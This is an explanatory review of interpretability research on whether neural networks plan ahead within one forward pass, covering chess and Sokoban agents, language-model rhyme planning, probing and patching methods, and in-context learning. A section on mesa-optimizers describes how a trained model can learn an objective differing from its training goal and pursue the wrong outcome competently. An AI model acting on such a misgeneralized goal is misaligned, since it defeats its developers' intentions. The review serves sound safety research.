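# Evidence of learned look-ahead inside single neural network forward passes

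## What one forward pass is and how researchers look inside it

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, that training adjusts. A trained network turns an input into an output through a fixed series of calculations, and one such run is called a forward pass. Some networks do difficult things in a single pass, such as picking a strong chess move in a position where a human player would stop and calculate.

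An answer produced in one forward pass has two possible explanations. The network may apply heuristics, rules that map features of the present situation to an output without representing later steps. Or it may use look-ahead, forming an internal representation of a future step and using it to choose the current one. The two are hard to tell apart from the output alone. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the knight fork, in which one knight attacks two pieces at once. Forks often win material, so a network could learn to play them purely for their geometry. A network that had worked out the capture after the opponent's reply would play the same fork, so evidence of look-ahead has to come from inside the network.

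Most of that evidence concerns three cases. One is Leela Chess Zero, a chess program whose network depends, in some hard positions, on information about its own following turn. Another is a group of agents that solve Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares. The last is Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, in which candidate rhyme words often become active before the model writes the line that ends with one of them.

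### The parts of a pass

Leela's network and Claude are both transformers, the design behind most current language models. A transformer divides its input into positions. In a language model each position holds a token, which is a word or a piece of one, and in Leela each position is one of the 64 squares of the board. For every position the network keeps a list of numbers, 768 of them in the version of Leela that Jenner and colleagues studied. The numbers a network computes on the way to its output are called its activations.

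The lists pass through a stack of layers, 15 in Leela. Each layer computes something and adds the result to what is already there, and this running total is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field's methods, write its state after layer ℓ as

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

Here h₀ is the encoded input, and the two terms in the sum are the contributions of layer k's attention heads and its feed-forward part. The formula leaves out some rescaling between layers. Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can examine what any single component added to it.

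Attention heads move information between positions. For each position, a head computes weights over the other positions, mixes their contents according to those weights, and adds the result to the stream. In a language model, a head can draw only on the current and earlier positions, while in Leela any square can receive information from any other. The feed-forward part transforms the contents of each position separately. After the last layer, an output head converts the stream into logits, which are raw scores for every possible next token or move, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities.

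The layers run in order, so layer 12 can use what layer 5 computed, but not the reverse. Many computations can happen in parallel, but a pass through 15 layers allows only 15 successive rounds of attention and feed-forward computation, and any look-ahead in Leela's network has to fit within them.

### Three settings that are easy to run together

The chess network is the clearest case because it works without written reasoning in the strictest sense. The full Leela program uses its network within a search procedure that explores many continuations, but Jenner and colleagues studied the network alone. It takes one board and, in one pass, gives a probability for every legal move. They also retrained it slightly so that it no longer needed the preceding positions as input. The network carries nothing over from earlier turns and has nowhere to write anything down.

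A language model runs one forward pass per token. It appends the new token to the text and runs again, so a line of eight tokens takes eight passes. Attention heads in later passes can read activations stored for earlier positions, so what the model computed at the end of one line of verse stays available while it writes the next. If a representation of a rhyme word becomes active early and shapes the rest of the line, it arises in one pass and later passes use it. The model does not state this plan in the text. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) likewise contrast computation inside the forward pass with chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer.

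The stored activations are a more limited memory than a notepad. Each layer in a later pass can use what the same layer received at earlier positions, which includes the results of the layers below it. But the first layers cannot use what the last layers produced, except through the tokens the model has written.

The Sokoban agents are recurrent networks. They carry a memory, an array of numbers, from each step to the next, and they may run several internal steps with the same weights before each action. Because each step can build on the result of the previous one, such an agent can do far more sequential work over a whole puzzle than a single pass through its layers would allow. It writes no words, but its memory can serve partly as a notepad, in numbers that nobody can read without special tools. Evidence of planning in such an agent is good evidence that training can produce planning,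 but much weaker evidence of how much planning fits into one pass of a transformer.

### Reading activations

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict one fact from a network's activations, such as the square on which a piece will land two turns later. If the probe succeeds on new inputs, the fact is recoverable from the activations, but the network may not use it. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) tested this with artificial data in which a property was irrelevant to the task. Probes could still predict the property well above chance, so the networks had encoded information that the task did not require.

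A probe can also compute the answer itself rather than detect it in the network. This is a particular concern in chess, because the position on the board already determines the best continuation, so a probe as powerful as a chess engine could work out future moves from the raw input. Researchers therefore prefer simple probes and compare them with a baseline. Barez and colleagues describe control tasks, in which the probe has to learn random labels. Its score on these tasks shows how much it can achieve through its own capacity. Jenner and colleagues instead trained the same kind of probe on a copy of Leela with random weights. A probe's failure is only weak evidence that the network lacks the information, which may be present in a form too complicated for that probe.

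The logit lens needs no extra classifier. It feeds the residual stream after a middle layer directly into the output head, skipping the remaining layers, to get that layer's provisional answer. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) applies a version of this to Leela and tests whether the provisional answers amount to real chess. It runs a round-robin tournament between the policies from the input and from each of the 15 layers, starting from 200 standard openings.

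A middle layer may hold information in a format that the output head cannot use, so the lens can produce nonsense even when the layer contains something relevant. Even a sensible output does not prove that later layers rely on that information. Barez and colleagues also describe a newer variant, the Jacobian lens, which estimates which tokens an activation tends to promote at the current position and at later ones. This makes it better suited to studying planning than a tool for predicting the next word. It works best in the middle of the network, roughly between 38 and 92 percent of the depth in Claude Sonnet 4.5. It can only identify single tokens, so words that the model splits into pieces are hard to recognize.

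### Changing activations

Researchers find out what a network uses by interfering with it. The crudest method is ablation, which sets a component's output to zero, or to its average over many inputs, to see what the network can no longer do. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain the weakness of this method with the sentence "The Colosseum is in", which a language model completes with "Rome". The activations carry the information that the sentence is English, that it concerns a particular landmark, and that it is about a location. Ablation can destroy all of this at once, so a wrong answer does not show which part mattered. Zero is also not a special value for the network, and ablation may put the network in a state that never occurs in ordinary use.

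Activation patching is more selective, since it replaces an activation with its value from another input. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these techniques for non-experts, describes three passes. The researcher runs "The Eiffel Tower is in" and saves the activations, then runs "The Colosseum is in" to get the normal answer, and then runs the Colosseum sentence again with one activation replaced by its saved value from the first run. Because the two sentences differ almost only in the landmark, a shift in the answer from Rome towards Paris means that the activation, at that layer and position, carried information about the landmark.

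The choice of the second input thus determines what the experiment can find. Heimersheim and Nanda note that with an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence, the same procedure would locate where the model represents which language the text is in. *Information Flow Routes* (2024) lists among the method's shortcomings that people have to design the contrasting inputs by hand and that the conclusions hold only for inputs of that type. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) compares several technical variants of the method on models of up to 6 billion parameters and finds that they can lead to different interpretations.

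The direction of the swap also matters. If putting activations from an altered input into the normal run breaks the behaviour, those activations were necessary for it. If putting normal activations into a run on the altered input restores the behaviour, they were sufficient. Heimersheim and Nanda use small invented circuits to show that these two tests can give different results. If component C needs both A and B, damaging A alone breaks the circuit, but restoring A alone doesn't repair it. If C needs only one of the two, damaging A alone has no effect, and a researcher who tried nothing else would wrongly conclude that A is irrelevant. Real language models contain circuits of the second kind, in which later attention heads sometimes take over when a researcher disables an earlier one. In one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, this backup made up for about 70 percent of the loss. A component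 can therefore be important in normal runs even if ablating it has only a small effect.

Patching only a single direction in the activations carries the opposite risk, because it can change the answer by a route that the network was not using. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes how this happens when a direction combines two components. One differs between the two inputs but has no effect on the output. The other could affect the output but is dormant because it is the same for both inputs. Patching along the combined direction activates the dormant component, which changes the answer.

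To steer a model, a researcher picks a direction, often the difference between the average activations on two groups of inputs, multiplies it by a chosen strength and adds it to the stream. This does not require a second run to copy from. Steering suits questions about look-ahead because researchers can insert a different future step and check whether the present output changes to fit it. Successful steering shows that the direction can influence behaviour, but the direction may act through several features at once. Barez and colleagues also warn that a direction found on one set of inputs may not work on another.

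### Log odds

All these interventions call for a measure of how much the output changed, and the chess studies mostly use log odds. If the network gives a move the probability p, the odds are p/(1 − p) and the log odds are the natural logarithm of that:

$$\text{log odds} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

In an invented example, a network gives the best move a probability of 80 percent, which is odds of 4 to 1 and log odds of about 1.39. A patch lowers the log odds by 2, to −0.61. This divides the odds by e², or about 7.4, which leaves odds of 0.54 to 1 and a probability of 35 percent. The same drop in log odds would take a move from 50 percent to 12 percent, but from 99 percent only to 93 percent.

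Researchers measure effects in log odds because the components of a transformer add to the logits. If a component raises one move's logit by 2 and leaves the others unchanged, that move's log odds rise by exactly 2, regardless of their starting value. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that the same contribution can change a probability by 1 percentage point or 40, depending on the baseline. However, a large drop in log odds may not change the move the network would play.

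### Features and transcoders

Probing and steering require the researcher to know what to look for. Without that knowledge, single neurons are a poor place to start, because most of them respond to several unrelated things. Researchers often train a second, simpler network to reconstruct the activations from a large set of directions, only a few of which may be active at a time. Many of these directions respond to one recognizable thing, such as a particular word, and researchers call them features. This description of the activations is useful but not unique. Barez and colleagues report that training the second network again from a different random start often recovers fewer than half of the features.

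A transcoder uses such features to approximate a feed-forward layer's output from its input. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature that reads from one layer can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones. Lindsey and colleagues trained one with 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku. They replaced the model's feed-forward layers with it and traced which features activated which others to produce the output for a given prompt.

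Lindsey and colleagues traced a substitute for the model that matches the original only loosely. According to Barez and colleagues, full replacement in an 18-layer test model left the most likely next token unchanged on only about half of the prompts. Lindsey and colleagues therefore add correction terms for each prompt, which remove the numerical difference but have no interpretation. They also copy the attention patterns from the original model without explaining them. This omission matters for planning, because attention carries a planned word from the position where it arises to the position where it has an effect. They estimate that the method gives satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they publish are the successes.

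For these reasons, Lindsey and colleagues treat each traced diagram as a hypothesis and test it on Claude itself by suppressing some features, injecting others and recording what changes. Some of the agreement between the diagram and the network's internal activity is automatic, because the intervention holds earlier layers at values that match the diagram's prediction. They therefore give most weight to changes in what Claude writes.

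## Look-ahead, planning, search and optimization told apart

Researchers use the words "planning" and "search" for very different findings, from a probe that predicts a later word to an algorithm that compares whole lines of play. It is easy to mistake evidence for a modest claim for evidence of a much bolder one. Five claims of rising strength cover the range:

1. A probe can read a future step from the network's activations.
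2. The network's current output depends on that representation.
3. The network computes consequences of the future step and passes them back to the current choice.
4. The network compares alternative continuations.
5. The network compares them by a goal that it represents.

Look-ahead begins with claim 2 and search with claim 4. "Planning" has no fixed place on the list. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, say an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and uses them to guide its actions. An agent could do all this by revising a single plan, without ever holding two at once, so this definition requires claim 3 but may not require claim 4. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set two conditions for planning in language models. A representation of a later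 word must cause the model to write that word (forward planning) and to write a context that the word fits (backward planning). Both conditions are causal, like claim 2, and don't specify how the model arrived at the word.

### What would establish each claim

Bush and colleagues compared their probes with a baseline, the same kind of probe trained on the raw Sokoban board. But even a probe that clearly beats its baseline shows little about planning. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of the model's future tokens, although the task requires no planning.

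Testing claim 2 requires an intervention, which can give a false positive when the activations it changes hold other information. For example, a chess square where a piece will land next turn often matters now as well, perhaps because an enemy piece stands on it. Replacing the activations at that square can make the network choose a worse move even if they contain nothing about a future move. Steering the network towards a different future step is a more convincing test.

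The intervention also has to affect the right output. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may already represent Austin when it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. Hanna and Ameisen point out that this isn't backward planning unless the representation also helps to produce the word "is", which the model could predict without knowing the capital. They contrast this with "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes "accountant". Even there, the accountant feature might raise the score of "an" directly, because its direction in the activations happens to be similar to the direction for "an". A model's output may also depend on look-ahead for some inputs but not others. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* argues that in some chess positions the look-ahead runs normally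 but learned preferences override it.

A network's present choice can depend on a represented future step because of a stored association, even if the network hasn't computed that step's consequences. For example, if a network has learned that a certain knight sacrifice and a certain rook move go together, representing the rook move would support the sacrifice, although the network has not worked out what the rook would do on its new square. To rule this out, an experiment has to trace information from the future step to its effects, and from there back to the present choice. Jenner and colleagues attempt this by cutting the attention links through which a rook on its future square could influence other squares, while keeping the link that represents the rook's move itself. They concede that the attention heads involved probably have simpler uses too, so lost look-ahead may not account for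 all the damage to the output.

Comparison is harder to define, because every policy network ends by converting scores for all the legal moves into probabilities. An image classifier does the same with its labels, so this step alone doesn't count as search. A claim that the network compares moves has to mean that it develops continuations of more than one and chooses between them by their outcomes. Good evidence would be a representation of two continuations in the same pass, together with an intervention on the outcome of one that changes the network's preference for the other. Finding two future moves in the activations is weaker evidence, since two separate heuristics could put them there. Jenner and colleagues studied one line of play per position and did not test comparison. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports evidence that the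 same network considers several lines.

To show that a network has a goal, a researcher would have to find a criterion that the network represents separately from the options, change it, and see the choice among the same options change to match across many situations. A set of scoring heuristics that usually favour the same outcome would look much like a goal in ordinary play, but it would fail this test because it has no single criterion to change.

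### Optimizers and bottle caps

A trained network that satisfies claim 5 comes close to what safety researchers call a mesa-optimizer. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) introduced the term in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, where they define an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, policies, plans or similar things for those that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". The definition concerns the system's internal algorithm, so good results alone cannot satisfy it. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it is not an optimizer because it runs no algorithm. The optimizer is the person who searched through possible designs for one that would hold water.

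Training is an optimizer in this sense, since it searches through possible weights for those that score well. Hubinger and colleagues call it the base optimizer. If it produces a model that is also an optimizer, they call that model a mesa-optimizer, from a Greek word for "below". They use the term for the whole network and warn against picturing a separate agent inside it.

The model's own criterion, the mesa-objective, may differ from the one used in training. "Risks from Learned Optimization" describes an agent that learns to navigate mazes in which every door happens to be red, so seeking doors and seeking red things earn the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors, an agent that had learned to seek red things would skilfully navigate to the wrong place. So a researcher who had established that an agent compares routes would still not know what it would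 do in a new maze.

Behaviour alone can't show whether a system is optimizing for an objective, because an observer can attribute an objective to anything. Hubinger and colleagues note that a bottle cap perfectly fulfils the objective of behaving like a bottle cap. They use "behavioral objective" for an objective inferred from behaviour and "mesa-objective" for the one the system's algorithm actually uses.

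Their example of a neural network optimizer is TreeQN, which *TreeQN and ATreeC* (2017) tested on a box-pushing task and a set of Atari games. To estimate how much reward each available action will eventually bring, the network runs a tree search over its internal representations of the states that actions would lead to. Human designers built this tree into the network, so TreeQN is an optimizer by design. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that training could produce a similar algorithm in a network without a built-in tree, and only that network would be a mesa-optimizer.

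There is no general and precise definition of "optimizer", so it is hard to judge whether a given model is one. For any network that seems to come close, it is hard to say how explicitly it must represent an objective to qualify.

### Optimization in training and optimization in use

Good behaviour can come from selection-time optimization, in which training selects among possible systems, or from run-time optimization, in which the finished system selects among possible actions or plans while in use.

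At the extreme, selection-time optimization produces a table with a good answer for each situation. Hubinger and colleagues state that such a model, which learns the output for each input independently, can never be a mesa-optimizer. It has no answer for a situation missing from the table. A planner produced by training works out its answer when the situation arises, so it can do well in positions that training never reached. But it also pursues its goal in those positions, so if the goal is slightly wrong, it will competently pursue the wrong outcome.

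Hubinger and colleagues use a toy model to show when training would favour a planner. They measure optimization in bits, each of which halves the set of remaining candidates. Training can apply P bits in total. Producing a model that applies x bits of its own in every situation costs f(x) of them. The rest goes into tuning the model's behaviour directly, and has to be spread over N situations that each require a completely different policy. The best x is then

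$$x^* = \arg\max_x \left[\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x\right]$$

In an invented example, training supplies P = 1,000 bits of optimization, and each bit of run-time optimization takes 20 of them. With 10 situations, direct tuning gives each one 100 bits, while using all 1,000 bits on a run-time optimizer gives each only 50. With 1,000 situations, direct tuning gives each one bit, but the run-time optimizer still gives each 50. Diverse environments therefore favour run-time optimization.

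This argument depends heavily on the assumption about completely different policies. Chess positions vary enormously, but one rule about knight forks helps in a great many of them. Because the model leaves out such rules, it amounts to a comparison between a planner and something close to a lookup table, and provides little evidence about whether a planner would beat a large stock of good heuristics. Hubinger and colleagues themselves say that the model makes many questionable simplifications.

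They also describe a pressure towards short programs. Listing every turn through one long maze may take more information than describing a general method for finding paths, so training that favours simple solutions could produce a general path-finder even from a single maze. A limit on running time has the opposite effect, because it favours rules prepared in advance. A transformer has such a limit, because each pass runs through a fixed number of layers.

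### Four hard cases

#### A knight fork played on geometry

A network that chooses forks purely by their geometry can still pass crude tests for the first two claims. A probe could predict the knight's capture next turn from features that encode only the present geometry. Patching the square of an attacked piece would also change the network's choice, because the heuristic gets the piece's location from that square.

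Jenner and colleagues reduce this risk by choosing altered positions that change Leela's preferred move but hardly affect the output of a weaker network. A shallow heuristic should be mostly insensitive to such a change. However, Leela may have subtler heuristics than the weaker network, so this filter makes a geometric explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

#### A mate in two found by simulation

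In one of their example puzzles, White gives up a knight on g6. Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. Chess players call this a mate in two because White moves twice, although it takes three moves if each player's turn counts as one.

Suppose a network represents the board after the pawn's capture, computes that a rook on h4 would leave the king no escape, and therefore raises the score of the knight move. That would satisfy the first three claims but would not be enough to count as search, since the network may have followed only this one line. It would be searching if it had worked out where several first moves led and kept the one that ended in mate. If it used a general test for checkmate to choose among them, it would also have a represented goal, at least for the length of the puzzle. A detector that responds only to a familiar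 pattern of rook and cornered king would be an intermediate case, a heuristic applied to a future board.

#### A network trained to imitate a search program

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, took positions from 10 million human games and gave Stockfish 16, a chess engine that searches, 50 milliseconds per legal move to estimate its winning chances. They then trained a transformer with up to 270 million parameters to predict these roughly 15 billion estimates. The training data contained the results of the searches but none of the lines Stockfish had examined. The network could match those results by learning its own form of search or by learning heuristics that usually give the same number. "Amortized" means that the computation for the search is done in advance, during training.

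The largest network solved 95.4 percent of 10,000 puzzles, and only 1.33 percent of the puzzle positions had appeared in training. That rules out a table of memorized positions, but heuristics can also generalize to new positions. The network ran again at each of its turns, so it could solve a puzzle without seeing the whole solution at the start. Stockfish itself solved 99.8 percent. Either heuristics that sometimes fail or an internal search that is too shallow could explain the gap.

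The network receives a position and one candidate move and predicts the move's value. A short hand-written program outside the network runs it for every legal move and plays the one with the highest predicted value. This comparison of next moves is built into the setup. Whether the network looks further ahead within each run is a separate question.

In 2019 Hubinger and colleagues thought that a network trained to play chess well without built-in search would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search. Ruoss and colleagues trained such a network, and it reached a grandmaster-level rating in fast online games against humans. It may have learned such a search, or strong play may require less search than Hubinger and colleagues expected. Both explanations are also possible for Leela, whose training also used the results of searches.

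#### A thermostat

A thermostat compares the measured temperature with a stored target and switches the heating accordingly. It represents its goal explicitly, but it doesn't represent future steps or evaluate alternatives, so it isn't an optimizer under the 2019 definition.

The essay *Selection vs Control* questions whether the definition, which covers only selection, should be so narrow. Selection can generate many options and evaluate each one before choosing, while control gets only one path through the world and has to correct its course along the way. A guided missile might reason about how to reach a goal without searching, by using a simple model of its target's location and a steering formula. A plant achieves complicated things with no apparent representation of a target. Chess programs are controllers that use search, since each game has to go well but the program can examine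 many moves before playing one.

The essay argues that a system could push powerfully towards some outcome through control alone, and that this might produce severe misalignment. If so, showing that a network doesn't search would rule out harm that the system explicitly plans, but would not show that the network is safe.

### In-context learning as gradient descent

The term "mesa-optimizer" also appears in research on a different ability, in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its input with no change to its weights. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) showed that a simplified attention layer can do this by performing a step of gradient descent, the same kind of procedure that trains neural networks.

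Their main case is linear regression. The input contains N examples, each pairing an input x with an output y, and the task is to find a matrix W such that Wx comes close to y. The error to minimize is

$$L(W)=\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert Wx_i-y_i\rVert^2$$

Gradient descent changes W in the direction that reduces this error fastest. Starting from W = 0 with a step size η, one step gives the following prediction for a new input x:

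$$\hat{y}=\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\,(x_i^{\top}x)$$

An attention head can compute exactly this sum if it leaves out the softmax, which normalizes the weights in ordinary attention. The head weights each example by how well its input matches the new one, then adds up the weighted outputs. Suppose the rule is y = 2x, the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4), and the new input is 3. The sum is 2 × 3 + 4 × 6 = 30. Half of that is 15, and multiplying by a step size of 0.4 gives the correct answer, 6.

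von Oswald and colleagues then trained such a layer on a stream of new regression problems. Its performance matched one step of gradient descent, even on inputs of a different scale from those in training. Networks with several layers learned a correction that improved on the plain method. They describe the trained networks as mesa-optimizers and conjecture that language models learn in context through similar mechanisms, though they expect their findings to explain only a limited part of a complex process. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023) extends the hypothesis to next-token prediction, proposing that the model fits a small temporary model to the text so far and uses it to predict what follows.

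Even if this is correct, it isn't look-ahead, because the network improves its fit to examples already in the input without needing to represent any later output. Jenner and colleagues call such algorithms "quite distinct" from what they study. It also fits the 2019 definition only loosely. A gradient step starts from one candidate and computes a better one, without generating others to choose from. In the construction above, the layer doesn't even calculate the error it reduces.

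Researchers dispute whether ordinary language models work this way. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, object that the supporting experiments trained networks directly on the regression tasks used to test them, whereas language models learn from general text. They also note that standard gradient descent averages over all examples, so the order of the examples doesn't affect the result. In-context learning is highly sensitive to order, which they confirmed with LLaMa-7B. This is evidence against plain gradient descent over the whole set, but not against every procedure that learns step by step.

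Another of Shen and colleagues' objections is weaker. The hand-built construction needs matrices in which more than 99.99 percent of the entries are zero, and LLaMa's matrices have far fewer zeros. But von Oswald and colleagues point out that only certain products of the matrices have to match, so the individual matrices could look quite different from the hand-built ones. Shen and colleagues conclude that the equivalence is still an open hypothesis.

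Later work suggests that training does not always produce gradient descent, even for regression. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) proves that training leads to one step of gradient descent under a particular condition on the data, and that in general it does not lead to plain gradient descent. In *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025), a 12-layer transformer did poorly when the target values came from a different distribution than in training, a change that gradient descent should handle. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) cites a similar failure as a sign of memorization.

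*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) called the evidence for mesa-optimization on simple supervised tasks overwhelming, which now looks too strong as a general statement. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) takes the middle position that the network learns an algorithm, but one fitted to the kind of data it saw in training. The algorithm also need not be gradient descent. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) found cases in which a small trained transformer mainly used a formula that gives the best fit directly, without improving it step by step.

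## Language model states that contain words not yet written

Later words in a text are often easy to guess from earlier ones, so any state that summarizes the earlier words well carries some information about what follows. Claim 1 requires only that a probe can read an unwritten word from a language model's activations, and the probe may succeed just by using this information. A fair baseline for text is therefore a predictor that receives only the preceding words.

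### Several words from one state

In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) tried to recover several upcoming tokens from a single hidden state (the residual stream after one layer at one position) of GPT-J-6B, an open model with 28 layers. The model continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York City". The state at "in" has to lead to "New", the next token, but it might also contain "York" and "City".

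Two of their methods used linear probes. One predicted the later token directly, and the other predicted the final-layer state from which the model would produce it. The remaining two methods took the state at "in", inserted it at the same layer at the end of an unrelated prompt, and let the model continue. One used a generic phrase as the prompt, and the other used ten vectors trained to make the model reproduce the original continuation.

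The trained prompt worked best. With it, the model's prediction for the token after next matched its original output in more than 48 percent of cases at some middle layers. A bigram baseline, which uses only statistics of adjacent token pairs, reached 20.1 percent. The linear probes did little better, at 20 to 30 percent on most kinds of token at layer 14. Pal and colleagues also built a display of the four tokens predicted from each state. For "Marty McFly from", it shows places such as Australia at early layers and "Back to the Future" at later ones.

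The 48 percent figure comes from favourable conditions. The test included only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which selects predictable text. The model also received the true next token before predicting the one after it. Given "New", a state that conveyed only "an American place" might be enough to produce "York". The bigram baseline accounts for common pairs, but not for a common pair combined with a rough idea of the topic.

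This intervention shows that the model can produce later tokens from a state moved into a different context. It doesn't show that the model uses the state this way in the original run. There, later positions can also attend to "Madison Square Garden" itself, so the model may write "York" without relying on any information about that word in the state at "in".

### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two explanations for why an earlier state contains information that later passes use. In pre-caching, the model computes something at the current position because it will be useful later, even if it is irrelevant now. With breadcrumbs, the features that help predict the next word also happen to help later. For example, representing that a text is a recipe helps predict both the next word and the words after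 it. A model would learn to represent this even if training rewarded it only for predicting the next word at each position.

Ordinary training encourages both. At each position the model predicts a token, and a loss measures the error. Because later positions draw on earlier ones through attention, an error at position j leads to corrections in the computation at j and at every earlier position. If θᵢ stands for the weights as the model uses them at position i, and ℓⱼ for the loss at position j, the total correction follows the gradient

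$$\nabla_\theta \ell=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=i}^{n}\nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_j$$

The terms with i = j improve each prediction directly. The terms with i < j encourage pre-caching, because they adjust the computation at one position to improve the prediction at a later one. Wu and colleagues remove these terms in what they call myopic training. Later positions can still use information from earlier ones, but no learning signal passes back through attention to make that information more useful. The myopia gap is the difference in loss between a myopic model and an ordinary one. A large gap means good performance depends on pre-caching.

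#### A task that requires preparation

They first built an artificial task in which pre-caching should pay. Each position n has a random number xₙ and a switch zₙ, which is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. The network has to output

$$y_n=z_n\sum_{i=1}^{10}\sin(10\,x_{n-i})+(1-z_n)\,x_n$$

The answer at each position is the current number xₙ when the switch is 0, and the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers when it is 1. A two-layer network can compute this by calculating sin(10xₙ) at every position in its first layer and adding up the ten previous results in its second. The sine calculated at a position is never used in that position's own answer. If the probability p that the switch is 1 is 0.01, there is a 90 percent chance that no later answer will depend on it either.

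Ordinary training still produced networks that computed the sines. With p at 0.01, the ordinary network had a loss of 0.096 and the myopic one 1.10, while always predicting zero gives a loss of 1.26. With p at 0.3, the losses were 0.003 and 1.03. The probing evidence was also unusually clean, because the sine of 10x has almost no linear relation to x, so a linear probe could not have computed it from the input. The probe could recover the current position's sine after the first layer and the sines from earlier positions only after the second, which is the order the two-step method requires.

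This is evidence that the network uses information about later positions, as well as that the information can be read from its activations, although it comes from comparing two training procedures rather than from changing one network's activations. It shows that a transformer can learn to prepare for later positions when the task requires it.

#### The gap in language models

Preparing for later tokens helped much less on ordinary text. Wu and colleagues trained 124-million-parameter models with GPT-2's design from scratch on 4.6 million passages of 64 tokens. The ordinary model reached a loss of 3.28, and the myopic model, which had no training signal to prepare for later tokens, reached 3.40. A model whose attention received nothing from earlier positions had a loss of 5.33. Access to earlier text therefore reduced the loss by 2.05 in the ordinary model and by 1.93, or 94 percent as much,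 in the myopic one.

They also measured how much preparing for later tokens worsens the prediction of the current one. Another model took its earlier states from the frozen ordinary network and optimized only the current prediction. It reached a loss of 3.26, just 0.02 better than the ordinary model, so the ordinary model gives up very little accuracy on the current token. At this scale, most of the useful information seems to be breadcrumbs. However, a small gap shows only that a model can do nearly as well without pre-caching, so an ordinary model may still do some.

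Wu and colleagues continued training eight models from the open Pythia family, with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, using each method on 10 million passages. From 70 million parameters upwards, the gap in loss grew with model size. These models had already had ordinary training, so the myopic runs started from networks that may have contained pre-caching, and their gaps are not directly comparable with GPT-2's. The passages were again only 64 tokens long, which leaves little room for long-range preparation. The trend makes pre-caching more plausible in today's much larger models, but the experiment did not include them.

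Arithmetic is closer to the artificial task. Wu and colleagues trained networks with GPT-2's design to multiply numbers of up to five digits. When every number was padded with zeros to ten digits, the ordinary network got 99 percent of the products of two five-digit numbers right. The myopic network got 5 percent right, down from 39 percent without the padding. They suggest that the ordinary network works on the product during its passes over the zeros. Training doesn't encourage a myopic network to do this, because the work doesn't help predict the next zero. The longer input also makes the relevant digits harder for it to find.

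#### A third source of readable features

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, describe another possibility, which they call circuit sharing. A transformer applies the same weights at every position, so weights that compute a feature where it is useful will also compute it at other positions, including some where it helps neither the current prediction nor later ones.

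Researchers developed a way to estimate how much each kind of training signal contributes to a feature, and applied it to a transformer that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. In any position, some squares have no effect on which moves are legal next. For the network's representations of those squares, the 95 percent intervals for the contribution ran from 0.55 to 3.05 for pre-caching (storing information for later tokens) and from 2.93 to 9.91 for sharing (using the same weights at every token position). Both contributed, and sharing probably contributed more. A feature that doesn't help predict the next token was therefore not necessarily stored for later use. The myopia gap cannot show which signal produced a particular feature, because myopic training leaves the shared weights in place.

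### How far ahead and over how many routes

A trained probe can add abilities of its own, so Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, did without one. They trained a compression network to turn a large block of activations into a single code from a fixed list, and then counted which codes occurred together. Their measure is mutual information, which is zero when one code reveals nothing about the other:

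$$I(A;B)=\sum_{a,b}p(a,b)\,\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

Here A is the code for the model's states on the prompt, and B is the code for its final-layer state at some later token. Compression discards an unknown amount of information, so only comparisons within one experiment are meaningful.

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues trained small transformers for each task. On sentences from an artificial grammar, where nearby tokens largely determine what can follow, the prompt states held the most information about the first generated token. They held about a fifth as much about the token ten positions later.

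The result was different for path-finding, where information about nodes later in the route stayed high. The prompt listed the connections between numbered nodes in random order, and the model had to write a route of four or six nodes from a fixed start to a fixed goal. On the short routes, the prompt states held more information about the second intermediate node than about the first. The model may have worked backwards from the goal, or the last step may have been less uncertain.

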